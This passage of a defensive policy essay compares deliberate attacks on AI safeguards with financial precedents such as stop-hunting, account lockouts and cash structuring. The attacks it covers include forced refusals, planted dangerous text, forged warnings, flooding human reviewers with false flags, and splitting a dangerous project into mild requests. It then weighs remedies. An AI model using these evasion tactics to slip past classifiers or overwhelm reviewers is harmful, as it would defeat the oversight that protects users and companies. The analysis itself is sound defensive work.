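Other ways of triggering safeguards deliberately are easier to block. Identifiers for each user make it less likely that one person's misuse gets everyone on an app suspended. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends them, or session identifiers for visitors who haven't logged in, but OpenAI does not require them. Even with identifiers, the whole organisation can lose access after repeated violations. OpenAI also asks companies to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, which is hard with visitors who never log in.

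### Who gains from the forced response

A stop-hunter profits from the forced sale itself, perhaps within minutes. An adversary who causes a refusal or shutdown has to gain indirectly, for instance by winning a rival's customers, and that gain may be slow and hard to predict.

But people attack websites under the same conditions. In 2025 Cloudflare, which protects websites, asked its customers about attacks that had flooded them with traffic. According to Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare DDoS Report*, 29% said they had identified the attacker, and 63% of those blamed a competitor. Digital Watch's *China now the top DDoS target, says Cloudflare* adds that 21% blamed state-linked groups and 5% had caused the disruption themselves by misconfiguring something.

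Only about 18% of all the customers surveyed blamed a competitor, and some of them may have suspected a competitor only because it had the most obvious motive. Still, unless nearly all of them were wrong, an indirect gain is enough to motivate a good number of attacks.

An adversary could also profit directly from an outage by betting against the shares of a company that depends on the AI service. If the bet was worth $10 million and the outage lowered the share price by 0.2%, the adversary would make $20,000 before trading costs. Share prices often move by more than 0.2% for no obvious reason, so the bet would be risky unless the outage was long or the company could barely operate without the service. The trade would also leave a record for investigators.

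### Why refusals rarely cascade

Selling at 45 brings the price closer to the stops at 44.80, and the sales those stops trigger can push it toward the next group. A stop-hunter may therefore have to pay only to reach the first group. But refusing one user's request doesn't change the danger score a classifier gives the next user's request, so an attacker usually has to cause each refusal separately.

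A cascade of refusals needs a special link between one refusal and the next, such as a refused message that stays in the conversation. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* describes another link, in which the company may temporarily apply more sensitive filters to people who repeatedly violate its policies. It removes the filters after a period with few or no violations.

This could leave an innocent user stuck under the stricter filter. Suppose, as an invented example, that someone sends 500 harmless requests a week. The normal filter wrongly flags 0.1% of them, and the stricter filter wrongly flags 1%. The company applies the stricter filter after any week with three or more flags and removes it after any week with fewer.

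This user would trigger the stricter filter by accident about once in 70 weeks. But the user can expect five false flags a week under that filter, so it stays in place for eight weeks on average. An outsider who got three flagged messages into the user's files could therefore cause about two months of extra refusals. The company could prevent this by checking whether the flags were correct before it tightened the filter.

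This feedback affects only one user, whereas a forced sale moves the price for everyone who holds the stock. The refusals would affect other users only if they counted towards a limit shared by several users, or sent enough traffic to a backup to overload it.

### Insiders and outsiders

The currency dealers in the FCA's cases held their clients' orders, so they knew where the stops were and how much each client would trade. An attacker who targets an AI safeguard is more likely to be an outsider, who doesn't know the cut-off or how close a customer is to being suspended. The attack is therefore less likely to succeed, and the attacker may have to spend time and money on experiments.

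Rough knowledge may be enough to trip a classifier, though, since blatantly dangerous text will set it off wherever the cut-off lies. Regulators can fine a bank, and the bank can dismiss its dealers, but an anonymous outsider in another country may face almost no expected penalty.

The bank cases probably also give a misleading picture of who hunts stops. The dealers left written evidence because they needed to share information with one another, but a trader who guesses that there are stops near a round number has no reason to tell anyone.

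There is some evidence of predatory trading by people other than the victim's broker. Brunnermeier and Pedersen cite Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that got into serious trouble in 1998. Business Week reported that Goldman Sachs and other firms that dealt with the fund had sold the same assets that the fund needed to sell. A separate study found that traders on the floor of a Chicago exchange had exploited what they knew about the fund's bets on US government bonds.

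These traders were somewhere between insiders and outsiders. The AI equivalent might be a contractor or former employee of one of the developer's customers. Such a person would know how the customer's software handles a refusal but would have no control over the safeguard.

### Prices and estimates

A stop-loss order at 45 is triggered when the share trades at 45. That price may be unusual, but it can't be mistaken, because the rule is about the price itself. A stop-hunter therefore has to move the price, which costs money. A classifier estimates how dangerous something is, and the estimate can be wrong, so an adversary can trigger it with harmless content, such as the altered photographs that set off guard models.

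An AI company can reverse a mistake, whereas an investor whose stop fires during a brief dip normally has to accept the sale. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals against account bans and overturned about 1,700 bans, roughly one for every 30 appeals. This doesn't show how many bans were wrong, since some innocent people won't have appealed and Anthropic may have rejected some valid appeals. OpenAI acknowledges that its cybersecurity checks may flag legitimate research, and customers can ask it to restore their access before the usual seven-day restriction ends.

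The difference is smaller if we consider why the investor placed the stop. The investor wants to sell if the share has lost value, and uses the price as evidence of that. If a hunter pushes the price down to 45 and it is back at 49 an hour later, the sale is very like a false positive. The same is true of the liquidations on Hyperliquid when the price of XPL futures tripled there but not on other exchanges. An exchange could reduce such errors by using prices from several markets, just as an AI developer can reduce false positives by retraining its classifier.

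### Account lockouts

Account lockouts are a better precedent than stop-hunting for most attempts to trip an AI safeguard. Anyone who knows an account name can lock out its owner by repeatedly entering wrong passwords. MITRE's *CWE-645*, an entry in a catalogue of software weaknesses, gives eBay as an example. The site displayed the highest bidder's user name and locked an account for a while after three wrong passwords, so an attacker could lock out a rival just before an auction ended.

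Suppose the rival has bid $300 for a camera and would go up to $450, while the attacker would pay up to $500. In an honest auction, the attacker wins at just over $450. With the rival locked out, the attacker wins at just over $300 and saves about $150. The seller loses that $150, while the rival loses nothing because they would have lost the auction anyway. An attack on an AI safeguard can follow the same pattern, for instance if an app's users barely notice an hour without it but its owner loses sales.

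The attacker in this example is an outsider who spends almost nothing and gains from the rival's absence without trading against the rival. One lockout also does not cause another. In all these ways, an attack that gets an organisation's AI account suspended is more like this example than like a stop-hunt.

MITRE rates the likelihood that attackers will exploit this weakness as high, though the rating is a judgement rather than a count of attacks. Products still have this weakness. GCVE's *Overly Restrictive Account Lockout Mechanism*, a page in a public database of security flaws, lists 17 examples. One, published in July 2025, affects Mitsubishi Electric industrial controllers and lets a remote attacker temporarily lock out legitimate users by repeatedly entering wrong passwords.

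MITRE suggests considering the network address behind log-in attempts as well as the account name, so that a stranger's failed attempts need not lock out the owner. OpenAI's user identifiers serve much the same purpose. MITRE also suggests making the computer that is logging in solve a small puzzle instead of locking the account, which adds little work for the owner but a lot for someone guessing thousands of passwords.

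The comparison is weaker for planted text. A website's operator can often see that wrong passwords are coming from an unfamiliar address, but an AI company may have no way to tell whether a dangerous paragraph in a customer's file was written by the customer or someone else.

### False alarms

A student who wants to postpone an exam might set off the fire alarm. Everyone leaves, because staying to check would be dangerous if the fire were real. The forged compliance notices in Xiao's experiments worked in the same way, because stopping is sensible if the warning is true.

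A burglar might use false alarms differently, by setting off a shop's alarm night after night until the owner stops responding. The aim is to make the safeguard useless against a later break-in.

An adversary could try the same thing with the staff who review an AI classifier's flags. Suppose the staff can review 200 flagged requests a day. The classifier normally flags 180 a day, of which 80 are dangerous, and the staff review them all. Then the adversary sends 820 harmless requests that the classifier wrongly flags. If the staff choose 200 of the 1,000 flagged requests at random, they will see only about 16 of the 80 dangerous ones. The classifier may still block the other 64, but nobody will investigate the people who sent them.

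The company could reduce the load by raising the cut-off. In the earlier example of a service with 100,000 requests a day, raising it from 0.80 to 0.95 would let through another 30 dangerous requests a day. So an adversary can trip a safeguard now to make it easier to stay below the cut-off later.

Too many reports can also bury the useful ones even when there is no adversary. US banks and other financial institutions must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by Congress's audit office, found that these institutions filed about 167 million such reports in fiscal years 2014 to 2023. Over the same period, law enforcement agencies opened only about 5.4% of them in the government's main search system. The reports are routine records rather than alarms, so an unread one may still prove useful later. But the volume makes it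 plausible that a company's reviewers could fall behind.

### Splitting cash deposits

The best-known precedent for staying below a threshold is structuring, the legal term for splitting up cash deposits to avoid a report under the same $10,000 rule. For example, someone with $27,000 in cash could deposit $9,000 on each of three days.

In 1987 the US Treasury began requiring banks to add together transactions they know were made by or for the same person in a single day. That deals with someone who makes all three deposits on a Monday, but people can still use different days or different banks, so US law also makes structuring itself an offence. FinCEN, the Treasury agency that collects the reports, defines structuring in its *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) as any pattern of cash transactions intended to avoid a report, regardless of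 the amounts or the number of banks or days.

Purpose is as hard to prove here as it is when a dealer trades near a client's stop. FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of a manual for bank examiners, gives the example of a customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday. The customer might be avoiding a report or might run a shop that takes in about that much cash. The manual tells banks to look into the customer's history and the nature of the transactions rather than assume that the customer is avoiding a report. FinCEN likewise says that a bank doesn't have to report a transaction as suspicious just because it is close to $10,000.

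Someone who wants help with a dangerous project might similarly spread it over many requests that each look harmless. An AI company that scores each request separately would miss this, as a bank would if it never added deposits together. But adding up is much easier for a bank. It can add three deposits of $9,000 to get $27,000, while the AI company has to judge whether three requests that each score 0.3 for danger are part of one dangerous project or are unrelated homework questions.

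Adding flags together can also make a rule easier to trigger. A company that counts flags for a whole organisation is more likely to notice misuse spread over several users, but any one of those users can then help get everyone suspended. Banks have a milder version of this problem. Some law enforcement agencies told GAO that large combined reports about unrelated people were not useful.

Lowering the threshold also makes splitting harder. Blankenship (2026) reports in *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* that some money transfer and similar businesses in Texas and New Mexico must now report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. Someone splitting $27,000 to avoid those reports would need at least 28 transactions instead of three. The lower threshold also produces reports on many more ordinary customers.

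Others want to raise the $10,000 reporting threshold, which was set in 1972. GAO calculated that, adjusted for inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023. An inflation-adjusted threshold would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014. A Senate bill described in the Office of Senator Kennedy's *Kennedy, Tim Scott introduce bill to cut red tape* (2025) would raise the threshold to $30,000. Congress faces the same choice as a developer setting a classifier's cut-off, except that the cash threshold is public.

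### Which precedent fits which threat

Stop-hunting remains the closest precedent for one kind of AI failure, in which each suspension makes the next more likely.

| Threat to an AI system | Closest precedent | What they share | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user gets a whole organisation suspended | Account lockout | An outsider can add to a count that affects someone else | The organisation can often give each user an identifier |
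| A forged warning stops an agent | False fire alarm | Stopping would be right if the warning were true | The agent may be able to check official records first |
| A flood of harmless flags hides dangerous requests | Repeated false burglar alarms | People stop responding, or respond too late | The classifier can keep blocking requests without the reviewers |
| Someone spreads a dangerous project over many mild requests | Splitting cash deposits | Each part stays below the threshold | Danger scores don't add up as dollars do |
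| A suspended model's traffic overloads its backups | Stop-loss cascade | Each forced response pushes the next system towards its limit | Nobody automatically profits from the overload |

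## Does it help to hide, randomise or soften a threshold?

Exchanges typically show traders the standing offers to buy and sell but hide the stop-loss orders they hold. Liston and colleagues think this secrecy is necessary to help prevent cascades, and their simulated Bitcoin market suggests one reason. A very large sale moved the price by about $3,000 (roughly 5%), while a purchase of the same size moved it by only about $1,000. The difference seems to have depended on which orders were waiting on each side, so a hunter who could see the stops would have a better idea which way to push the price.

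Secrecy also keeps away the speculators who, as Osler argued, might otherwise cut a cascade short.

### Price limits and the end of stop orders at the NYSE

Stop-limit orders can end a cascade early. In the earlier example, stops on 20,000 shares at 45 pushed the price down to 44.80, where it triggered a second group of stops. Suppose the first group had been stop-limit orders with a limit of 44.90. Brokers would have sold 10,000 of the shares, the price would have stopped at 44.90, and the second group would not have been triggered. But the owners of the other 10,000 shares would still hold them, and would have no protection if bad news then took the price to 40.

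A limit protects less against a deliberate hunter. In the simple stop-hunt, the hunter made 500 by selling 500 shares and buying them back after stops on 1,000 shares had fired. If those stops had a limit of 44.50, only half the shares would sell at first. The hunter could then buy the other half from their owners at 44.50 and still make 375.

The New York Stock Exchange went further, announcing in a notice to traders, *Elimination of Stop and GTC order types* (2016), that it would accept no new stop orders from 29 February 2016 and would cancel existing ones after trading closed on 26 February. According to Markets Media's *Industry Seeks to Short Stop Orders*, members of an SEC advisory committee had generally blamed stops without a price limit for much of the trouble on 24 August 2015. The NYSE's chief operating officer, Stacey Cunningham, said the exchange was acting "despite the pushback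 from investors".

The notice added that brokers could still accept stop orders from clients. A broker can watch the price and send the exchange an ordinary market order when the price reaches the stop. The exchange then receives much the same order as before, so the reform may have changed where stop orders are held more than how many there are.

It is hard to say whether the reform made cascades less likely. The NYSE made other changes at about the same time, including wider price limits in the opening auction on NYSE Arca. Cunningham said in a statement in Finextra's *Nyse outlines actions to prepare market for volatile trading* that many market makers had also changed their practices since August 2015. A calmer market afterwards would not show which change had helped. The exchange also called for industry-wide safeguards on stop orders and market orders, so it did not consider the problem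 solved.

### The case for secrecy

Brunnermeier and Pedersen see predatory trading as an argument against very strict disclosure rules, because a fund that publishes its positions helps others work out what it will have to sell. They cite a committee on investor risk, which accepted in its guidelines that large hedge funds need to limit the detail in their reports for this reason. Market makers in London preferred to report large trades late, which gave them time to reduce their exposure before others could exploit it.

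But a fund in difficulty may need to ask for a loan to cover a temporary shortfall, which reveals that it is short of money. Brunnermeier and Pedersen think the fear of predators might make such a loan impossible.

Secrecy has a different purpose in bank stress tests. Each year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, estimates how much large banks would lose in a severe hypothetical recession and uses the results to help set how much capital they must hold. Banks want to do well, so the worry is that they will learn to stay below the test's thresholds without becoming safer.

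Leitner and Williams (2020), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, analyse whether a regulator should reveal its model. In their setting, a bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. With some invented numbers, suppose the safe asset always pays $1. The risky asset pays $2 in normal times and ω in a crisis, where ω is between 0 and 1. A crisis has a one-in-ten chance, and if the bank is holding the risky asset, the crisis costs the rest of society $8.50. Compared with the safe asset, the risky one is worth

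- 0.80 + 0.1ω to the bank
- 0.1ω − 0.05 to society, which bears the extra expected loss of 0.85.

The bank therefore always prefers the risky asset, while society is better off with it only if ω is above 0.5. The bank knows ω, but the regulator has only a rough estimate from its model. If the bank buys the risky asset and the estimate is below a passing level, the bank fails the test and has to switch to the safe asset.

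If the regulator reveals a passing estimate in advance, the bank buys the risky asset even if it knows that ω is only 0.1. If the regulator keeps the estimate secret, the bank risks failing. Suppose failure costs the bank $2 and the asset is worth about $0.85 to it. The bank will then buy only if its chance of passing is above 2/(2 + 0.85), or about 70%. A low ω makes a passing estimate less likely, so secrecy discourages the worst investments.

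Secrecy may also discourage good purchases. A bank with an ω of 0.6 and a 60% chance of passing would stay out, although society would prefer it to buy. Leitner and Williams show that the regulator can deal with this by making the test easier. In their model, full secrecy is always better than full disclosure if the regulator can choose the passing level freely.

However, they find that partial disclosure can be better still, for instance if banks are very keen on risk. They also find that full disclosure is better than full secrecy if the regulator has to use the same passing level for banks that differ enough from one another.

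The second qualification probably matters for AI services, whose customers range from hospitals to game studios. If they all faced the same secret cut-off, a hospital that fears losing its access might avoid asking legitimate medical questions, while the cut-off would hardly deter a customer with little to lose. A company could reduce this problem by giving verified customers in sensitive fields a different cut-off, but it would have to check who they are.

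### The case for openness

The Federal Reserve has recently moved towards disclosing more about its stress tests. In 2025 it proposed publishing each year's draft scenarios by 15 October, for at least 30 days of public comment, and detailed documentation of its models by 15 May (summarised by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, 2025). The Federal Reserve (2026) finalised its changes on 30 September by a vote of six to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*).

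Governor Miran (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, argued that disclosure would let regulated firms know what to expect, make the regulator more accountable and improve the test by exposing it to outside criticism. Governor Waller (2025), in a statement with the same title, added that disclosure would build confidence that the process was fair. Banks had complained that they could prepare as well as they knew how and still fail the test unexpectedly.

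Governor Barr (2025) opposed the proposals. He expected banks to buy riskier assets wherever the published models underestimated the risk, and to adopt temporary hedges that would reduce their losses in the test but that they couldn't realistically maintain in a real crisis. If many banks did this, they might end up holding the same assets, which would create a new danger for the financial system. He also thought outside comments would weaken the test over time, because banks would object to models that were too harsh and keep quiet about ones that were too lenient.

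Barr pointed out that the Federal Reserve can't take back a published model until the model changes materially. This is less of a problem for an AI company that retrains its classifiers every few months. His prediction about lenient models applies more directly to AI companies, since a customer has much more reason to complain about a wrongly blocked request than to report a dangerous one that got through.

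All these arguments concern people who want to stay below a threshold. A bank, for example, doesn't want to fail its own stress test, and a rival can't easily make it fail. Hiding a classifier's threshold does little against someone who wants to trigger it, because they can use blatantly dangerous text. Hiding a stop does protect investors, because a stop-hunter may run out of money before reaching it.

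An AI company can therefore keep its exact cut-offs private and still tell customers a good deal about what happens when they are crossed. A customer whose request fails needs to know that a safeguard stopped it, which document triggered it, how long any suspension will last and how to appeal. This gives an adversary some idea of what triggering the safeguard would achieve, but most adversaries could find that out by opening an account.

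### When announced checks deter more

Openness can also help when a company can check only a small part of what people do. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) uses speeding as a model for deciding whether to tell students what an exam will cover. The answer depends partly on how much effort learning and monitoring take.

Suppose police can watch 10 miles of a 100-mile road, and speeding is worth $10 a mile to a driver. The result depends on the fine for each mile of speeding on a stretch that the police are watching:

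| Fine per mile | If the police keep the location secret | If they announce it |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | The expected fine is $5 a mile, so the driver speeds on all 100 miles | The driver slows down for 10 miles |
| $150 | The expected fine is $15 a mile, so the driver never speeds | The driver slows down for 10 miles |

Keeping the location of speed checks secret spreads the deterrent over the whole road, which works only if the fine is large enough to matter to drivers who are unlikely to be caught at any one point. If the fine is small, it is better to concentrate the checks in one place and tell drivers about them. The Barcelona School of Economics describes similar reasoning by Professor Eeckhout, who studied a police practice of announcing speed checks. The police had found in trials that the announcements reduced speeding but weren't sure why.

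A classifier can read every request, but there are too few human reviewers to check everything it flags. If the worst penalty for misuse is losing an account that is free to replace, random review will deter few people. The company might do better to announce that staff will read every flagged request about, say, biological weapons. But people would then know which requests staff are less likely to read, and anyone who wanted to waste the reviewers' time would know exactly what to send.

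### Random rewards

A rule can be public in outline but unpredictable in detail. *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) studies a worker who has two tasks and knows which one is easier. The employer doesn't know, but wants a reasonable amount of work on both. If the worker knows the rewards in advance, the employer will find it hard to stop them from concentrating on one task.

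Suppose the worker has ten hours to divide between answering customers quickly and answering them accurately. The employer will toss a coin at the end of the week, then pay $30 an hour for one kind of work and $10 for the other. Ten hours on speed would earn either $300 or $100, an average of $200, while five hours on each would earn $200 whichever way the coin lands. A worker who dislikes risk therefore has a reason to split the time.

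This works only if the worker dislikes risk enough. A worker who cares only about average pay will spend all ten hours on whichever task is easier. Randomness also costs the employer more, because a worker who bears more risk will want higher pay. Ederer and colleagues find that randomness is most attractive when the worker only weakly prefers one task to the other and the employer particularly values a balance between them.

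Customers who depend on a single account with an AI service are in much the same position as the cautious worker. Luck with any one account matters less to an adversary with thousands of replaceable accounts, because closures and survivals average out across them.

### A threshold drawn at random

One trigger rule might fire when a measured quantity reaches 100, while another might fire when it reaches a secret level drawn at random between 90 and 110, with every level equally likely.

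| Level of the quantity | Chance that the fixed rule fires | Chance that the random rule fires |
|---|---|---|
| 89 | 0% | 0% |
| 95 | 0% | 25% |
| 99 | 0% | 45% |
| 105 | 100% | 75% |
| 110 | 100% | 100% |

Someone who wants to stay below the fixed threshold can safely go to 99. Suppose each unit is worth $1 to them, and they lose $50 if the rule fires. Under the random rule, going from 90 to 99 would gain them $9 but cost them an average of $22.50 in penalties, so they do better to stay at 90.

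The random rule makes the evader give up nine units, but a customer whose harmless conduct measures 95 is now stopped a quarter of the time. A fixed threshold of 90 would restrain the evader about as well but would stop this customer every time, so randomising is at least gentler on honest customers than lowering the limit.

Someone who wants the rule to fire can push past 110. Suppose the quantity is at 80 and raising it by one unit costs $1. Tripping the fixed rule costs $20. Tripping the random one costs at most $30, and an adversary who pushes gradually and stops as soon as the rule fires still pays $20 on average. If tripping the rule is worth $300 to the adversary, a possible extra $10 hardly matters.

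Randomness can protect the rule's owner if pushing is expensive and the adversary must choose the size of the push in advance. Suppose each unit costs $1,000 and a successful push is worth $25,000. Against the fixed rule, the adversary spends $20,000 and makes $5,000. Against the random rule, a push to 110 costs $30,000 and loses $5,000, and smaller pushes lose more on average because they may fail. But an adversary who can push gradually still makes $5,000 on average.

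It may be even easier to trip a rule that draws a new threshold for each request. A request that scores 95 has a 25% chance of tripping it, and four such requests have a 68% chance of tripping it at least once. An adversary who can easily send more requests just needs to keep trying. Randomising the threshold is a reasonable way to discourage people from staying just below it, but it does much less to stop such an adversary from tripping the rule.

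Randomness is more useful for preventing a chain reaction. In the earlier cascade, all the stops were at 45 or 44.80. If the pension fund had sold 40,000 shares instead of 30,000, the price would have ended at 44.40. If investors had instead spread the same 50,000 shares' worth of stops evenly between 45 and 44, the fund's sale would have taken the price to 44.90, and the stops only to about 44.80. Each cent of decline would have triggered 500 shares of selling, half of what the buyers at each cent could absorb.

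Companies that rely on an overloaded AI model could do something similar by having their software choose among the backup models at random, in proportion to each model's spare capacity. This would make them less likely to overwhelm one backup while another sat idle, though some companies would get a backup that suits them less well.

### Smaller and slower responses

Randomising a threshold does little to stop people from triggering it deliberately, so the more promising remedies reduce what they gain by doing so. The simplest is to start with a mild response, such as Anthropic's switch to a weaker model or OpenAI's warning before a suspension.

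In an earlier example, a rival would gain $20,000 from an hour's outage. An attack had a 90% chance of causing the outage and a 1% chance of costing the rival $1 million, so it was worth $8,000 on average. If the first response were to send only the flagged requests to a weaker model, most customers would hardly notice, and the rival might gain $1,000. The expected gain would then be $900, against an expected penalty of $10,000.

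A mild first response gives real misusers more time. Suppose a customer sends 20 dangerous requests a day and the classifier misses 5% of them. A seven-day warning period would allow about seven more dangerous answers. That might be acceptable for insults but not for help with a nerve agent. The first response should therefore be stronger where one mistake could be catastrophic.

Averaging also softens a rule, because one unusual result then has less effect. The Federal Reserve will average banks' stress test results over two years, starting in 2028. It expects its changes to reduce the yearly swings in capital requirements by about half, according to 鲍's Chinese-language report *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*.

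Averaging does little to prevent someone from triggering a threshold deliberately when doing so is cheap. The AI service that normally has 20 flags an hour suspends itself at 50. If it used the average of the past six hours instead, an outsider would have to add 180 dangerous requests rather than 30, which might cost $5 instead of $1. But in a real emergency with 100 flags an hour, the average would not pass 50 until the third hour, delaying the company's response by two hours.

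### Confining the response to its source

A rule that acts only on whatever triggered it gives an outsider much less power over other people. OpenAI's user identifiers make this possible for accounts, and a shutdown rule could likewise suspend only the recipe app without affecting the bank.

The same idea works for documents. In the earlier example of the lawyer with ten emails, the software could check each email separately, leave out the dangerous one and summarise the other nine. It would need to tell the lawyer which email it left out, since otherwise an adversary could use the safeguard to hide evidence.

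This takes ten checks instead of one, and checking the parts separately can miss a danger that appears only when someone reads them together. The software could run one more check on the finished summary, which would catch some of these cases but make the lawyer wait longer. Checking the parts separately also doesn't help much if the adversary can add text to a document the lawyer needs, because leaving out that document may be what the adversary wanted.

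Suspending individual accounts has a similar weakness. Someone who misuses the service through 50 accounts can lose one and carry on with the other 49. The company can still combine evidence across accounts to decide whom to investigate, as long as it doesn't automatically punish everyone in a suspect's organisation.

### Asking a person first

Whether human confirmation of a wide shutdown is worth the delay depends on how often the alarms are real.

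Suppose an hour's suspension of the model on which 500 companies depend costs them $500,000 in total, and staff need 15 minutes to check an alarm. If the provider suspends the service before checking, a false alarm costs its customers $125,000. If it checks first and the alarm is real, the harm continues for 15 more minutes. When one alarm in ten is real, checking first is better on average unless the harm in those 15 minutes would exceed $1.125 million. When only one in a hundred is real, that figure rises to about $12.4 million.

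The more often adversaries set off the alarm, the stronger the case for checking an alarm before acting on it. But a patient adversary can then use false alarms to slow the response to a real attack. A company that faces catastrophic risks might immediately suspend only the most dangerous capability and have staff decide whether to suspend the others.

The company also has to decide what happens if nobody answers in time. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its own agents pauses the activity by default, which limits how long a real danger can continue but lets a flood of false alarms force a pause. The opposite default would keep the service running but let the adversary delay a justified shutdown.

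### A second signal

Requiring two signals to agree also makes a rule harder to trip. In the invented service with 100,000 requests a day, a cut-off of 0.80 blocked 80 of 100 dangerous requests and wrongly blocked 100 harmless ones. Suppose the company adds a second classifier that catches 90% of dangerous requests and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and that the two classifiers make their mistakes independently. If the company blocks a request only when both flag it, it will wrongly block about five harmless requests instead of 100, but it will also block only 72 dangerous ones instead of 80.

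Real classifiers often make the same mistakes, which would reduce the benefit of adding a second one. But a second classifier could help more against a deliberate attack than these figures suggest. Shi and colleagues' altered photographs rarely worked on any guard model except the one they were made for, so an attacker would have to fool both models at once. Someone who has both models' parameters may be able to do this, which is a good reason to keep the choice of the second model private.

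Two classifiers that detect the same thing won't stop someone who plants openly dangerous text, because both will flag it. The second signal has to come from a different source, such as official records for a compliance notice, or the model's actual answers for a shutdown rule that counts flagged requests.

For pictures, the second signal might be what the user asked for. Shi and colleagues cite earlier findings that a strongly unsafe picture can make a guard model reject a request even if the accompanying words are harmless. A company could let a request through when the user only wants to crop a photograph and a separate model classifies it as an ordinary street scene. But if the company relied on the words alone, anyone could get a dangerous picture accepted by asking for something innocent.

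### Restoring service quickly

The adversary's gain often depends on how long the response lasts. The rival that would gain $20,000 from an hour's outage would gain only about $2,000 from a six-minute one. Even with a 90% chance of success, that would not cover a 1% chance of losing $1 million.

Restoring the service quickly doesn't help if the adversary can immediately trip the rule again. Ten six-minute outages add up to an hour, and the requests that trigger each one might cost only a dollar. The company needs to block whatever set off the rule before it restarts the service, or at least stop counting further requests from the same source towards the threshold.

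The drawback is that the company may restore access before it understands a real danger. It could restore ordinary uses first and leave the suspected one switched off. Quick appeals can restore individual accounts that were blocked by mistake, but they need staff who can tell an innocent customer from a persuasive guilty one. Even an obvious mistake can be permanent if the company has no way to lift a block, as OpenAI says is the case for the user identifiers it blocks.

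### Testing for forced false positives

Developers routinely measure how often a safeguard blocks ordinary harmless requests, but that doesn't show how easily someone could deliberately make it block them. The guard models that Shi and colleagues attacked seldom flagged ordinary photographs but usually flagged the altered ones.

A developer could test for this too, by taking a set of harmless requests, letting testers add text, images or documents that an outsider could realistically supply, and counting how many requests the safeguard then blocks. Shi and colleagues have published their code, which developers of similar guard models could build on. The developer should repeat the test whenever it retrains the classifier, since later versions of Llama Guard were easier to trip.

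If the safeguard blocks none of 300 requests tested with a particular attack, the developer can be about 95% confident that the attack would trigger a block on less than 1% of similar requests. The developer would learn little about other attacks, and a real adversary will look for the one that works best. So the test is more useful for finding weaknesses than for proving that there are none.

Fixing those weaknesses may make a safeguard miss more dangers, as happened with the two defences that Zhang and colleagues tried, so a developer should measure missed dangers again after every fix. Leaving them alone is also risky, because users tired of false alarms may turn the safeguard off, as Shi and colleagues warn.
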